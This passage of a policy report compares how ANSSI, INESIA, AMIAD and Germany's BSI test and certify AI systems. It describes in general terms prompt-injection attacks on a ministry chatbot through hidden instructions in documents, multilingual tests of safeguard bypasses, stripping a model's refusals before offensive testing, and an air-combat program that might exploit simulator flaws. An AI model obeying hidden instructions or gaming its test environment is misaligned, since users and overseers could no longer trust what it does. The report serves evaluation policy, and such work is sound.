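Strubel made a similar but broader argument under oath on 30 April 2026 before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he said that no existing method can give AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for classical software, that their evaluation remains imperfect, and that nobody has mastered their certification.

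Strubel gave two practical reasons. When an AI system behaves abnormally, it is often impossible to say for certain whether someone attacked it or the model malfunctioned. Correcting a model also means retraining it rather than applying an ordinary patch, and retraining has different timescales and uncertainties.

The first reason creates a problem for ANSSI's definition of its field, because if investigators can't tell an attack from a malfunction, they can't know at the outset whether a case belongs to the agency. The second reason is slightly too strong. The exercise had shown that a supplier can often block a particular attack with a filter, without changing the model. But the weakness remains, and an attacker may find a way round the filter.

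Strubel was also worried about many organisations depending on the same models. An AI that writes code may repeat the same mistake everywhere, whereas human programmers make different ones. Two weeks later he warned the defence committee of a "monoculture" that could create weaknesses across the whole digital economy. Certifying a single product would do little to reduce that risk.

### Certifying a firewall and certifying an assistant

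To see where the difficulties arise, suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for a firewall, the ministry wants one for its chatbot, and both go through the usual procedure.

1. **Stating the claim.** The manufacturer claims that no outside connection reaches the internal network unless a rule allows it. For any connection, a tester can say whether this was true. The ministry can make one equally clear claim, that the chatbot never shows a clerk a file the clerk has no right to read. Its second claim, that the chatbot never obeys instructions hidden in a document, is harder to define. The chatbot has to read documents and use what they contain, and whether a sentence is information or an order can depend on the context.

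2. **Looking inside.** The laboratory reads the firewall's source code and finds the part that compares each connection with the rules. It can read the chatbot's application code in the same way. The model, however, consists of billions of numbers, none of which contains a rule against leaking files. The American developer may not hand them over anyway.

3. **Attacking the product.** The laboratory tries forbidden connections, malformed data and known tricks on the firewall. This doesn't prove that the firewall has no flaws, and Strubel acknowledged that reading source code does not reveal every vulnerability either. But if the firewall correctly blocks one type of connection today, it should block the same type tomorrow. For the chatbot, the laboratory writes 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, and none of them works. Statistically, it can then be 95% confident that fewer than about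 0.3% of such documents would succeed. An attacker who sent 10,000 of them might still succeed up to 30 times. Even this estimate holds only for documents like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for wording that the laboratory did not try.

4. **Deciding.** If the firewall meets its stated requirements, ANSSI can certify that version. For the chatbot it has a success rate and a list of failed attacks, and someone has to decide what rate is low enough. The answer depends on what the chatbot can do, so the same model might pass in one ministry and fail in another.

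5. **Investigating an incident.** A year later, each product lets something through. The manufacturer's engineers compare the firewall's records with its rules and code, and can probably find the cause. The ministry learns that its chatbot revealed a confidential paragraph. A hidden instruction, poisoned training data or an ordinary error could have caused this, and the records may not show which.

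6. **Repairing it.** The manufacturer changes a few lines of code, and the laboratory concentrates on the parts that the change affects. The model's developer retrains the model. This may stop the leak but also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the laboratory has to repeat all its attacks.

Certification could still cover much of the chatbot. If the application checks a clerk's access rights before passing any file to the model, the model never receives files the clerk may not read, so it cannot reveal them. That check is ordinary software, which a laboratory can test as it would a firewall. It would not stop a hidden instruction from making the chatbot send out a document the clerk may read, but the ministry could reduce this risk by not letting the chatbot send anything.

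Frequent updates do not have to prevent certification either. ANSSI's security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, already covers services that change every day. Strubel described how French teams at S3NS, a Thales service built on Google technology, inspect and test each of Google's updates and have access to the source code. Reading a model's code would reveal much less, so the teams would have to rerun a large set of attacks after every update. This would be closer to UK AISI's testing than to traditional certification.

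ANSSI has begun to plan evaluations of this kind and wants an outside contractor to review its approach. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported on 25 August that the agency, much in demand to assess products and systems that contain AI, had issued a call for tenders for this review, intended for a working group named Sepia. Seeking a review is sensible, given that ANSSI's director had said four months earlier that nobody had mastered AI certification. The call also suggests that ANSSI had not yet settled its method.

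AI will change the certification of ordinary products as well, because models are becoming better at finding flaws in software. Strubel, whose agency had no access to Mythos at the time, told the inquiry that certification must take this into account. A future European rule might require companies to have AI tools analyse their products before sale. Strubel warned that Europe could then come to depend on whoever supplies the tools.

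### What ANSSI has tested so far

Most of ANSSI's public work on AI is advice. Besides the risk analysis, it has published security recommendations for generative AI and, with the BSI, for AI programming assistants. This advice can help an organisation protect itself, but none of the documents reports results for a named model.

ANSSI came closer to a working system in 2025, when it supported the deployment of Albert, a generative AI tool that the French government's digital directorate, DINUM, developed for the administration. This probably involved some examination of Albert's security, but the agency's activity report mentions neither tests nor results. In July 2025, ANSSI also surveyed the market for AI products that detect and respond to attacks, but the survey did not evaluate how well the products work.

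ANSSI, CNIL, PEReN and a French cybersecurity research programme started a project called PANAME in June 2025 to build an open-source library for privacy audits of AI models. These audits check, for example, whether someone can recover personal data from a trained model. The partners spent 2025 specifying the software and planned to release it during 2026. The library would cover only one kind of weakness, but it could give ANSSI and others a testing tool that produces repeatable results.

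ANSSI's role under the AI Act could also lead to tests. In September 2025 the French government decided to spread market surveillance among existing sectoral authorities, coordinated by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) and the consumer protection authority (DGCCRF). ANSSI will advise these authorities on the cybersecurity of AI systems, while PEReN will advise on performance and robustness. If an authority suspected that a medical AI system was easy to manipulate, it could ask for ANSSI's expertise but would remain in charge of the case. ANSSI spent part of 2025 working out how this arrangement would operate.

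The agency's notice of 4 December 2026 on AI and cryptography is a different kind of evaluation. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. ANSSI judged the results theoretical. The attack they describe would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, far more than the best attacks already known. But its method is new, and others might improve it. Some of the results strengthen confidence in FrodoKEM, a more conservative standard that uses lattices without special structure.

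To reach this judgement, ANSSI needed cryptographers who could read the papers and tell a practical threat from a theoretical one, not access to an AI model. An independent group of cryptographers, who received the papers about two weeks before publication, had already assessed them, and ANSSI largely agreed with their analysis. But ANSSI can also turn such a judgement into requirements for French products. It advises organisations to move all sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and to combine the new methods with established ones, in case either proves weak. From 2027 the most critical products will need protection against quantum attacks to obtain its "qualification", and from 2028 all other products will too.

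## INESIA: four French bodies under the national security secretariat

ANSSI is one of the four members of INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle), which represents France in international work on AI safety. The others are Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a group of experts at the economy ministry who help public authorities examine online platforms. The government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. The SGDSN, the national security secretariat to which ANSSI belongs, steers INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE).

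Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality and that the state created no new entity for it. Its members follow a common strategy but remain separate organisations, each with its own staff, budget and other duties.

### From a planned centre to a national institute

The think tank Institut Montaigne called for a French evaluation centre in 2024, and in May of that year Inria and LNE agreed to set one up. According to LNE's *AI: LNE and Inria sign ambitious partnership agreement* (2024), the partners wanted to study security risks and develop ways of measuring general-purpose models. They also planned to write new tests and offer test facilities to companies and public bodies, starting with uses that the AI Act covers. A regular international campaign would certify how well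 general-purpose models perform particular tasks. Certifying performance is easier than certifying security, because a laboratory can count how many questions a model answers correctly.

Inria also had separate agreements with ANSSI and PEReN, and Le Voyer said the four had been working on evaluation together for more than a year. INESIA gave this cooperation a name and a common strategy, and put a largely civilian project under the joint direction of the national security secretariat.

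The people involved describe INESIA's purpose differently. *LNE's Role in AI Evaluation and Security within INESIA* (LNE, 2025) puts national security first and public trust second. Le Voyer stressed the AI Act, and said INESIA differs from other countries' institutes because it works within a regulatory framework and does not deal only with security. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said at the launch that the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy. A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), mentions INESIA in the same passage as the "cafés IA", public discussions about AI planned throughout France.

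One institute can pursue all these aims, but they require different tests. The SGDSN needs to know whether a new model makes attacks on hospitals easier. An authority enforcing the AI Act needs a reliable way to measure the errors of a medical device. A member of the public choosing a chatbot may mostly want to know how well it works in French.

### What each member brings

ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks and its experience with licensed laboratories, although its own method for evaluating AI is still under development.

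Of the four bodies, LNE has the most experience of testing AI. It has specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. General-purpose chatbots have existed for only a small part of that time, so most of these evaluations probably concerned narrower systems. Evaluators of a narrow system can usually define the right answer in advance, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, but this is harder for a model that can write essays and break into networks.

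The laboratory's AI team is small. SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), a profile of the department's head, reports fifteen engineers and PhDs, regularly joined by doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and trainees. The profile lists Delaborde's affiliations as LNE and INESIA.

Inria provides researchers who can develop new methods. Karteek Alahari, its deputy scientific director for AI, said in the same interview as Le Voyer that many teams around the world study evaluation but there is no organised movement, while new models come out every month. Inria also helps arrange access to European supercomputers. With the national computing organisation GENCI, it put together the French bid for an "AI Factory", through which researchers, companies and public administrations can get computing time. Evaluators could use such machines to test models whose weights are public.

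PEReN's experience is with companies that do not readily explain how their products work. It cooperates with RegalIA, an Inria project begun in 2020 that builds tools to identify how the algorithms of platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. The Court of Auditors and other public bodies have asked the project for help. An investigator who studies a platform from outside has much the same problem as an evaluator with black-box access to a model, since both have to choose inputs, compare the outputs and infer what happens in between.

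The four bodies complement each other well in testing AI systems under the AI Act. Le Voyer said that INESIA would provide measures, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15, which set out the requirements for high-risk AI systems, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight. Suppose an authority wants to check software that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. LNE could assemble applications from people with known qualifications and measure how often the software ranks them sensibly. ANSSI could test whether an applicant can rank higher by hiding instructions in a CV. PEReN could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age or name. If there were no good measure of how well the software explains its rankings, Inria could work on one.

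The four bodies' combined expertise has larger gaps for frontier models. None of the four specialises in biological or chemical weapons, so INESIA would need outside experts to judge a model's answers about pathogens. ANSSI's defenders could assess many hacking tests, but France's offensive specialists work elsewhere. Tests for deception or loss of control would probably fall to Inria's researchers. AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, is not a member of INESIA.

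### Who would sign for a model

INESIA is not a legal entity, so it could not sign the agreement if an American developer offered France three weeks of access to an unreleased model. Inria and LNE are public establishments and can make contracts in their own names. ANSSI and PEReN are departments of the state, so the state would have to sign for them.

If the developer signed only with Inria, the two would have to settle in the agreement whether ANSSI's staff may use the model and whether LNE may see the results. An agreement with all four members would avoid this but would probably take longer to negotiate. The members would also have to decide whose computers to use, who leads the tests and who may publish. They could settle most of this in advance with a standard agreement. Without one, they might spend much of the three weeks on these arrangements.

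The developer might also worry about who else will see the results, because the DGE helps coordinate the French authorities that enforce the AI Act, and INESIA's tasks include supporting them. The risk is limited for a frontier model, since only the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on models, but it is greater for a company that also sells AI systems in France.

The DGE may also have a conflict of interest over French developers, because its job is to support French industry. The country's leading model developer is Mistral AI, and a poor result for a Mistral model would be awkward for the directorate, which might prefer not to publish it. The SGDSN's presence gives some protection, since its main concern is security. Publishing the test methods, and deciding before a test what to publish afterwards, would add to it.

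### The work programme and the money

LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer's version adds a research programme and new benchmarks where existing ones are inadequate, for example in French.

The SGDSN counts a roadmap for INESIA among its recent strategies, alongside those on space, cybersecurity and foreign information manipulation, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of a 2026 hearing. The strategy on information manipulation, published that February, aims in part to strengthen France's capacity to evaluate the risks that AI creates in this area. ANSSI would not find these risks through its usual search for weaknesses, because a model that writes convincing propaganda on request is working as intended. Evaluating them is one way INESIA could add to ANSSI's work.

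The best-funded part of the work is a research programme called "Évaluation de l'IA". In November 2025 the government included it among 15 programmes that share €300 million from France 2030, the national investment plan. The French government's *France 2030* (2025) describes the programme's aim as establishing a national "ecosystem" for the evaluation and cybersecurity of AI. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) notes that Inria launched the programme in September 2026 with €13.5 million. That is about a third less than the €20 million average for the 15 programmes.

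Inria runs the programme as the state's "programme agency" for digital research. According to an Inria presentation (2025), the state entrusts it with managing the agency, which brings research organisations and other partners together around national programmes. Le Voyer said in early 2025 that INESIA's part is to "consolidate" the research programme Inria leads and to involve the wider scientific community. INESIA does not appear in the government's announcement or LaLIST's notice.

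The €13.5 million is therefore research money under Inria's management, and INESIA cannot simply spend it on testing the next frontier model. The research should still help all four members, for instance by producing a better way to measure whether a model hides its abilities. But the programme launched 28 months after the agreement between Inria and LNE, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

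No staff figure or budget for INESIA itself appears to be public. LNE wrote at the launch that France 2030 supports the institute, but gave no amount. LNE's fifteen-person AI team is the clearest indication of the available staff, and it also works for the laboratory's other clients.

The 2027 state budget bill, presented on 1 October 2026, contains no article on AI. In *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, Boero (2026) could not clearly identify in the bill the €655 million that the prime minister had promised for AI in June. The money may be spread across several ministries, which would also make it hard to see what INESIA's members receive for evaluation.

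Bruno Bonnell, who is in charge of France 2030, said companies should add private investment to the public money for the 15 programmes. This is reasonable for most of the programmes. But in AI evaluation, the companies with the most money and the most interest in the results include the developers of the models, so Inria would have to choose its sponsors carefully.

### Joint tests and the first publication

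France joined the international network of AI safety institutes before it founded INESIA. ActuIA's *After ChatGPT* (December 2024), a review of the national AI strategy, noted that France was the only EU member state in the network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". France founded INESIA less than two months later. Campus France describes it as a way for the country to "play a full role" in the network. The AI Office holds the EU's own seat.

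Le Voyer explained that the network's member institutes in several countries run the same benchmarks on the same models and interpret the results together, so that they can also examine cultural differences, for example in bias.

The exercise presented around the Paris summit in February 2025 tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute led it, and evaluators from France, the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and other members took part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Another AI model and human annotators both graded the answers.

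Such a test can show, for example, that a model that refuses in English to help forge an invoice agrees in another language. The network's report on the exercise found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on it alone could mistake a grading error for a difference between languages. The report recommended clearer instructions for the human annotators and translations that take local culture into account.

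France again took part in a further exercise in 2025, which tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cybersecurity. Methods for testing agents were still immature, so the participants focused more on problems with the tests than on the models' scores.

These exercises gave French evaluators practice alongside more experienced colleagues. They also put the evaluators in contact with the AI Office outside any enforcement case, which may make it easier for the two to compare methods later. However, other institutes led both exercises, and the multilingual one used models that anyone could download, so they are weak evidence that INESIA could evaluate a restricted frontier model on its own.

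INESIA's members have also worked together in France, for example on ANSSI's risk analysis for the Paris summit. For the same event, Inria announced a public ranking of language models in French, prepared with LNE, GENCI, the government's AI coordinator and Hugging Face. One of its tests uses questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination. A ranking like this can help a ministry choose a chatbot that writes good French, but a model's examination results do not measure how well it resists attack or how much it would help a criminal.

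INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents the publication as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety while it is far behind the United States and China in building models. The strategy has some logic, because a country can become good at testing models without building the best ones, as Britain has, provided that developers cooperate or publish their models' weights.

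### Whether coordination is enough

The main argument for INESIA's design is that France already had the people it needed. A new institute would have had to recruit from the same small group of specialists, probably taking some from ANSSI, Inria and LNE. It would also have needed secure premises and computers, some of which the members already have. Le Voyer also argued that public researchers must take part because evaluators cannot make progress without access to the latest science. Evaluators who stay at Inria keep that access, and those who stay at LNE continue to see how companies use AI.

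Bonnell said the 15 research programmes would help end the habit of working in silos. Coordination can also help in AI evaluation, where separate teams could easily build four versions of the same test, or miss a weakness because each assumed another had checked it.

The main argument against the design is that frontier models need evaluators who do little else. When a developer offers access, the team must have its tests ready and start within days. ANSSI's staff may then be dealing with an attack on a hospital, and LNE's may have contracts to complete. The SGDSN can set priorities for ANSSI, which belongs to it, but it has less control over a research institute and a laboratory with their own management. INESIA is weakest at testing new models quickly, which is Britain's greatest strength. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced it, using ranges it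 had prepared beforehand.

Even if Inria spent its programme's entire €13.5 million in one year, that would be only about a fifth of UK AISI's annual funding. The comparison is somewhat unfair to France because it leaves out what the four members spend on evaluation from their own budgets. But nobody has published that sum, and much of it presumably pays for work the members would do without INESIA.

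INESIA has no legal personality, but it could still have its own specialists and laboratory. UK AISI and ANSSI are parts of the state rather than separate legal entities, and the state can employ staff and run laboratories on their behalf. The SGDSN could give INESIA a permanent team in the same way, without founding a new organisation. Germany's new institute, which began in 2026 with staff from two existing authorities, is closer to this model.

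The wish to avoid new bodies also has limits. Boero reported that by October 2026 the government had created a dedicated AI authority, ARIANE. If France can justify a new authority, it is hard to argue that a few dozen permanent evaluators for INESIA would cost too much.

It would be sensible to leave the testing of AI systems under the AI Act largely as it is. This work is varied and needs knowledge of many industries, and the four members can share it from separate offices. For frontier models, a permanent team could prepare tests, hold the agreements with developers and call on the members for help with particular questions. This could also make French expertise easier for the AI Office to use, since it would have one group to approach instead of four.

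French laboratories may get another way to assist the Office. The 2024 review of the AI strategy noted that France coordinated the only project preparing the EU's future testing facilities for the AI Act. Under the Act, such facilities can give independent technical advice to the Commission and to national authorities. If the Commission designated a French laboratory as one of them, the laboratory could help the Office without going through the SGDSN, and a developer would have less reason to suspect that the results were meant for a security agency.

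## AMIAD: the French defence ministry's AI agency

The French armed forces have their own AI specialists at AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense), which is outside INESIA. The agency develops AI for the defence ministry, buys it from companies and checks it before the forces use it. A slide in AMIAD's *Journée IA et Défense* (2024) summarises its mission as putting AI into production, and testing is one step in that process.

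AMIAD opened on 1 May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, came from Google DeepMind. At an Assemblée nationale hearing in January 2025, he said the ministry had already identified about 400 uses for AI when he arrived, but needed to get them into service faster. After decades of relying on outside companies, the ministry also wanted its own experts. Much of its data is secret, and it wants to keep some uses, such as those related to nuclear deterrence, in state hands.

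### Mandate, staff and computers

According to the agency's internal rulebook, *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (Bulletin officiel des armées, 2024), the director answers to the minister through an executive committee that the minister chairs. The committee also includes the chief of the defence staff and the head of the DGA, the ministry's arms procurement agency. The director is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI and issues formal opinions in that role.

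Rondepierre said AMIAD would eventually join the ministry's new digital commissariat, and that the ministry could consider the move from the end of 2026. He expected to keep reporting to the minister. No decision appears to be public.

AMIAD's main site is in Bruz, near Rennes, on the premises of the DGA's centre for information technology. Its researchers work at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, and it has an office in Paris. AMIAD had 105 people at Bruz on 1 January 2025, after taking over about fifty experts from existing teams, and planned to reach 300 by the end of 2026. That required a net gain of about eight people a month, slightly more than in 2024, and Rondepierre expected many experts to leave for industry. *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*, a page from AASSDN, an association of former members of the military secret services, still gave 300 as a target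 in March 2026. No later headcount appears to be public. The 2025 headcount alone is seven times that of LNE's AI team, although many of AMIAD's staff build AI rather than test it.

The ministère des Armées ordered Asgard, which it called Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange. It was due to be fully operational at the end of 2025. The share of its time available for testing is not public. Testing a finished model needs much less computing power than retraining one. Rondepierre warned in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defence would occupy the ministry's entire existing computer.

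### Testing before military use

AMIAD's quality, certification and data unit checks whether the agency's own products meet their requirements and sets the method for evaluating outside products. Engineers in four AI departments can examine other developers' work, and security experts work on protecting AI systems. The rulebook also allows AMIAD to label or certify defence AI products, but no such certificate appears to be public.

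The quality unit reports to the head of project management, who is also responsible for meeting deadlines. If the unit finds a serious fault shortly before a delivery, its manager has a reason to play it down. ANSSI's certification scheme avoids this problem by leaving the tests to laboratories with no ties to the developer.

AMIAD has not published a list of requirements. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that the agency audits outside tools for security and "alignment", to know precisely what is inside them. By alignment he presumably meant whether a tool behaves as the ministry intends. He also said that engineers know very exactly what effects their systems have and can explain those effects. This is hard to believe of a large language model, though it may be true of a program that helps a gunner aim. Two weeks later, ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle*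 (2025), a press release presenting a risk analysis that AMIAD had co-signed, stressed how difficult it is to find the cause of an AI system's error.

Rondepierre's hearing and later announcements give some idea of the agency's work. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense* reports the robot project in the last row.

| System | Partner | What is publicly known about testing |
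|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the ministry | The ministry's departments | AMIAD delivered it in 2024; no results |
| Anti-drone gun with aiming assistance | The army's technical section | The army showed it in an exercise in the Larzac; no hit rates |
| Tools that detect influence campaigns and deepfakes | The cyber command | In operation since 2024; details secret |
| AI for air combat | The air force, Dassault Aviation | Simulation first, then flight; no results |
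| Pendragon, a force of robots under a shared AI | The army | Deployment due by 2027; no results |

Rondepierre said that the chiefs of staff seemed rather satisfied with the anti-drone gun. Their reaction is encouraging, but they saw a demonstration, not an evaluation. To judge the gun, an outsider would need to know how many drones it hit, with and without the AI, and in what conditions.

The DGA is AMIAD's closest partner. It provides many of the agency's support services and still runs many of the programmes that use AI, including the combat drone. AMIAD advises on such programmes and sits with the DGA, the defence innovation agency and the army on a panel that judges outside proposals, according to a call for projects from the ministère des Armées. Companies that want to take part need computing facilities accredited for at least "restricted" information.

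AMIAD builds tools for the cyber command, Comcyber, but does not operate them. *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (ministère des Armées, 2025) describes a competition that Comcyber and the innovation agency ran to find ways to secure AI systems. AMIAD and DGA experts attended the award ceremony, where two entries won prizes. The competition suggests that the forces were still looking for ways to protect their AI from attack.

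### Air combat: from the simulator to the aircraft

The air-combat project is the best-documented example of how AMIAD intends to test a weapon system. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a very large number of engagements and adjusts its behaviour based on rewards for outcomes such as surviving or hitting its opponent.

Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD was working with the air force to get access to simulators to test the algorithms. The agency would consider how to put them in an aircraft only once they worked in simulation. Some French companies already had demonstrators, and Rondepierre had asked whether these could fly soon. Established practices had been an obstacle, though he considered some of them legitimate, and he gave no date.

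In June 2025, AMIAD signed a research agreement with Dassault Aviation, which makes France's fighter aircraft. Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l’Agence ministérielle pour l’IA de défense* presents the agreement as an example of "doing with", AMIAD's term for developing AI jointly with a partner.

One possible requirement follows from what Rondepierre said about command. A commander can approve each shot or can set the conditions for firing in advance, which may be the only option when the enemy jams the radio link. If the conditions are set in advance, a tester can count how often the program fires outside them. As with the documents used to attack the chatbot, a test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the true failure rate. But simulated engagements are easy to run in large numbers, and 300,000 without a failure would lower that limit to about 0.001%.

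However, a program can learn to exploit an error in the simulator, such as letting an aircraft turn more tightly than the real one can. Testing the program on a simulator it didn't train on, and then in flight with a safety pilot, would help detect this.

Weapons must also pass a legal review. Rondepierre thought that AI changed the kind of evidence this review needs but did not call the review itself into question. He said he could give parliament proof, for any system, that AMIAD had followed the ministry's ethical rules. The requirements for the air-combat program and any test results do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the project has got.

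### Links with civilian evaluators

AMIAD has worked with all four members of INESIA at least once, on the risk analysis that ANSSI presented a week after the government announced the institute. The collaboration produced a paper but no joint test.

AMIAD's rules allow its research department to host joint teams with Inria, among others, and to give outside laboratories operational data, computing time and money. The department may also publish its research when security permits. In February 2026, the agency set up a joint robotics laboratory with ENSTA, an engineering school, to share technology and resources, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées : Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA*.

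No public agreement appears to give INESIA any of AMIAD's staff, computing or test results. Inria and LNE would probably have announced a substantial partnership with AMIAD, as ENSTA did. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence against a partnership with ANSSI, because ANSSI and AMIAD are both part of the state and could cooperate under an internal arrangement that neither has to publish.

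INESIA could also ask AMIAD for advice. Rondepierre said that other ministries consult AMIAD through the usual interministerial channels, and the SGDSN, which jointly steers INESIA, is central to many of them. But such contact is not automatic. In January 2025, AMIAD was not working directly with Viginum, the SGDSN's service for countering foreign digital interference, although both had an interest in detecting influence campaigns.

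### What INESIA could borrow

The classified supercomputer Asgard would be most useful for testing models whose weights are public. Evaluators could load a Chinese open-weight model onto it, train away the model's refusals and let it attack a simulated network. If Asgard has no connection to the internet, as is usual for classified computers, the model could not reach real systems by mistake. Asgard would be of little use for testing closed models, since an American developer is unlikely to put its weights on a French military computer.

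AMIAD could also help civilian evaluators reach the offensive specialists ANSSI lacks, because it already works with Comcyber, which carries out the armed forces' cyberattacks. General Emmanuel Naëgelen, the head of Comcyber, says in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 75* (2026) that AMIAD helps the forces obtain good AI models and enough computing power.

There is a precedent for lending such people, since Comcyber would support ANSSI in a major crisis that exceeded the agency's capacity. The two prepared for this before the 2024 Olympics, and Naëgelen was ANSSI's deputy director general until 2025. But an evaluation would not count as a major crisis, and Comcyber also struggles to keep its specialists.

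AMIAD's engineers, many of whom presumably have security clearance, could compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about real attackers. They also have experience adapting language models, which is useful when removing a model's safeguards before a test.

The main objection to borrowing them is that AMIAD builds and buys the kind of systems it would test. In a job advertisement, *Expert IA spécialisé en traitement de données capteurs signal*, the defence ministry asks a single engineer to develop models, help specify contracts and evaluate industrial projects. Combining these roles makes sense inside the ministry, because someone who has built a model often knows where to look for faults, but an outside evaluator should not have a stake in the result.

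The conflict is clearest with Mistral AI. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that the ministry signed a three-year framework deal with the company in December 2025 and that AMIAD manages it. According to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, the partnership covers arms contracts, naval mission planning and the Pendragon robots. A buyer has strong reason to look for faults in a model soldiers will depend on, but much less reason to publish them. Rondepierre listed the credibility that Mistral gains from working with the forces among the partnership's benefits.

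AMIAD may also become a larger supplier. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the DGA is revising its contract clauses so that military systems can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD. AMIAD would then compete with some of the companies whose products it evaluates.

Secrecy would further limit what INESIA could do with the results. Rondepierre declined to describe AMIAD's cyber work in a public hearing. He also said the ministry still handles secret data much like paper documents in a safe, which makes it hard to combine data with different classifications. AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* reports that France now treats defence AI as an essential security interest. This designation is almost identical to the EU treaties' wording for information a member state may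 withhold, so it could help France keep AMIAD's findings from the AI Office.

Many of AMIAD's questions are also too military to help civilian regulators. An authority that checks software for ranking job applicants has little use for knowing whether a program can read satellite images under jamming. Military and civilian interests overlap in hacking, influence campaigns and the security of AI systems. AMIAD is not known to have specialists in biological weapons, another area where INESIA lacks expertise.

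The most promising arrangement would be for AMIAD and Comcyber to lend a few named people for hacking tests of models that the ministry does not plan to buy. INESIA could then publish the method and the overall result but keep the details of the attacks secret. AMIAD's staff should not take part in any test of a Mistral model.

A planned military centre may produce test methods, which are easier to share than results. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence on 12 November 2026. The centre is due to open in Rennes in summer 2027 with at least 34 staff, half of them French. It will work on common methods for evaluating military AI but will not develop AI services for the forces, so it should be less exposed than AMIAD to the conflict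 of interest that comes from building AI as well as evaluating it. Six allied countries have shown interest but none has formally committed, and a meeting in March 2027 is supposed to settle who takes part.

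## The BSI's criteria and audits for AI systems

Germany's BSI has published several criteria catalogues, which list requirements for AI systems and the methods auditors use to test them. It mostly leaves the audits to others. ANSSI, by contrast, is still developing its method for evaluating AI, and AMIAD has not published its requirements.

### The agency and its AI teams

The BSI has its headquarters in Bonn and belongs to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. Those services sometimes have reason to keep a software flaw secret, while the BSI's job is to get flaws fixed. A developer deciding whether to show the agency an unreleased model may want to know who else in the ministry will hear about the results.

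In information security, the BSI can make demands as well as give advice. The BSI Act requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to prove every three years that their systems are secure. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, complained about the agency's requirements for this proof. An operator who doubts that a requirement applies must tell the BSI immediately and cannot plead uncertainty later, but the BSI has no deadline for answering. In January 2026, according to CloudComputing-Insider's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*, the agency also opened portals for reporting security incidents and for registering under NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity rules for important companies and services.

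None of these duties is specific to AI. An AI system that helps control a power grid would presumably be covered by the proof its operator must provide every three years, like any other software. The BSI Act also lets the agency examine IT products on the market and ask their manufacturers for technical information. In 2025 the BSI found flaws in password managers, though it still recommended using them. It could probably examine a released chatbot too, but its right to ask for technical information is much weaker than the AI Office's right to demand a model's weights.

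Many teams at the BSI work on AI. In 2019 the agency set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work on test criteria, methods and tools and to answer the federal government's questions. A unit for AI security has been growing in Saarbrücken since August 2021, and *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung* describes its work as close to research. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2024), the BSI's overview of the subject, lists fifteen authors, as many people as LNE has in its whole AI team, though some of the fifteen may not work on AI full-time.

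Some of the agency's staff are also skilled at attacking secure systems. A BSI team used AI methods to win two disciplines of an international contest in breaking cryptographic hardware in 2018, and won the whole contest in 2020. The team was attacking hardware rather than AI, but testing an AI system for weaknesses requires some of the same skills.

### From traffic signs to A5

The BSI's early work on testing AI concerned cars. In mid-2019 the BSI and the association of the TÜVs, Germany's technical inspection companies, began to draw up requirements for AI in transport. A car has to recognise a stop sign in the rain, or when the sign is dirty or damaged. A tester can produce thousands of images of signs in these conditions and count the errors.

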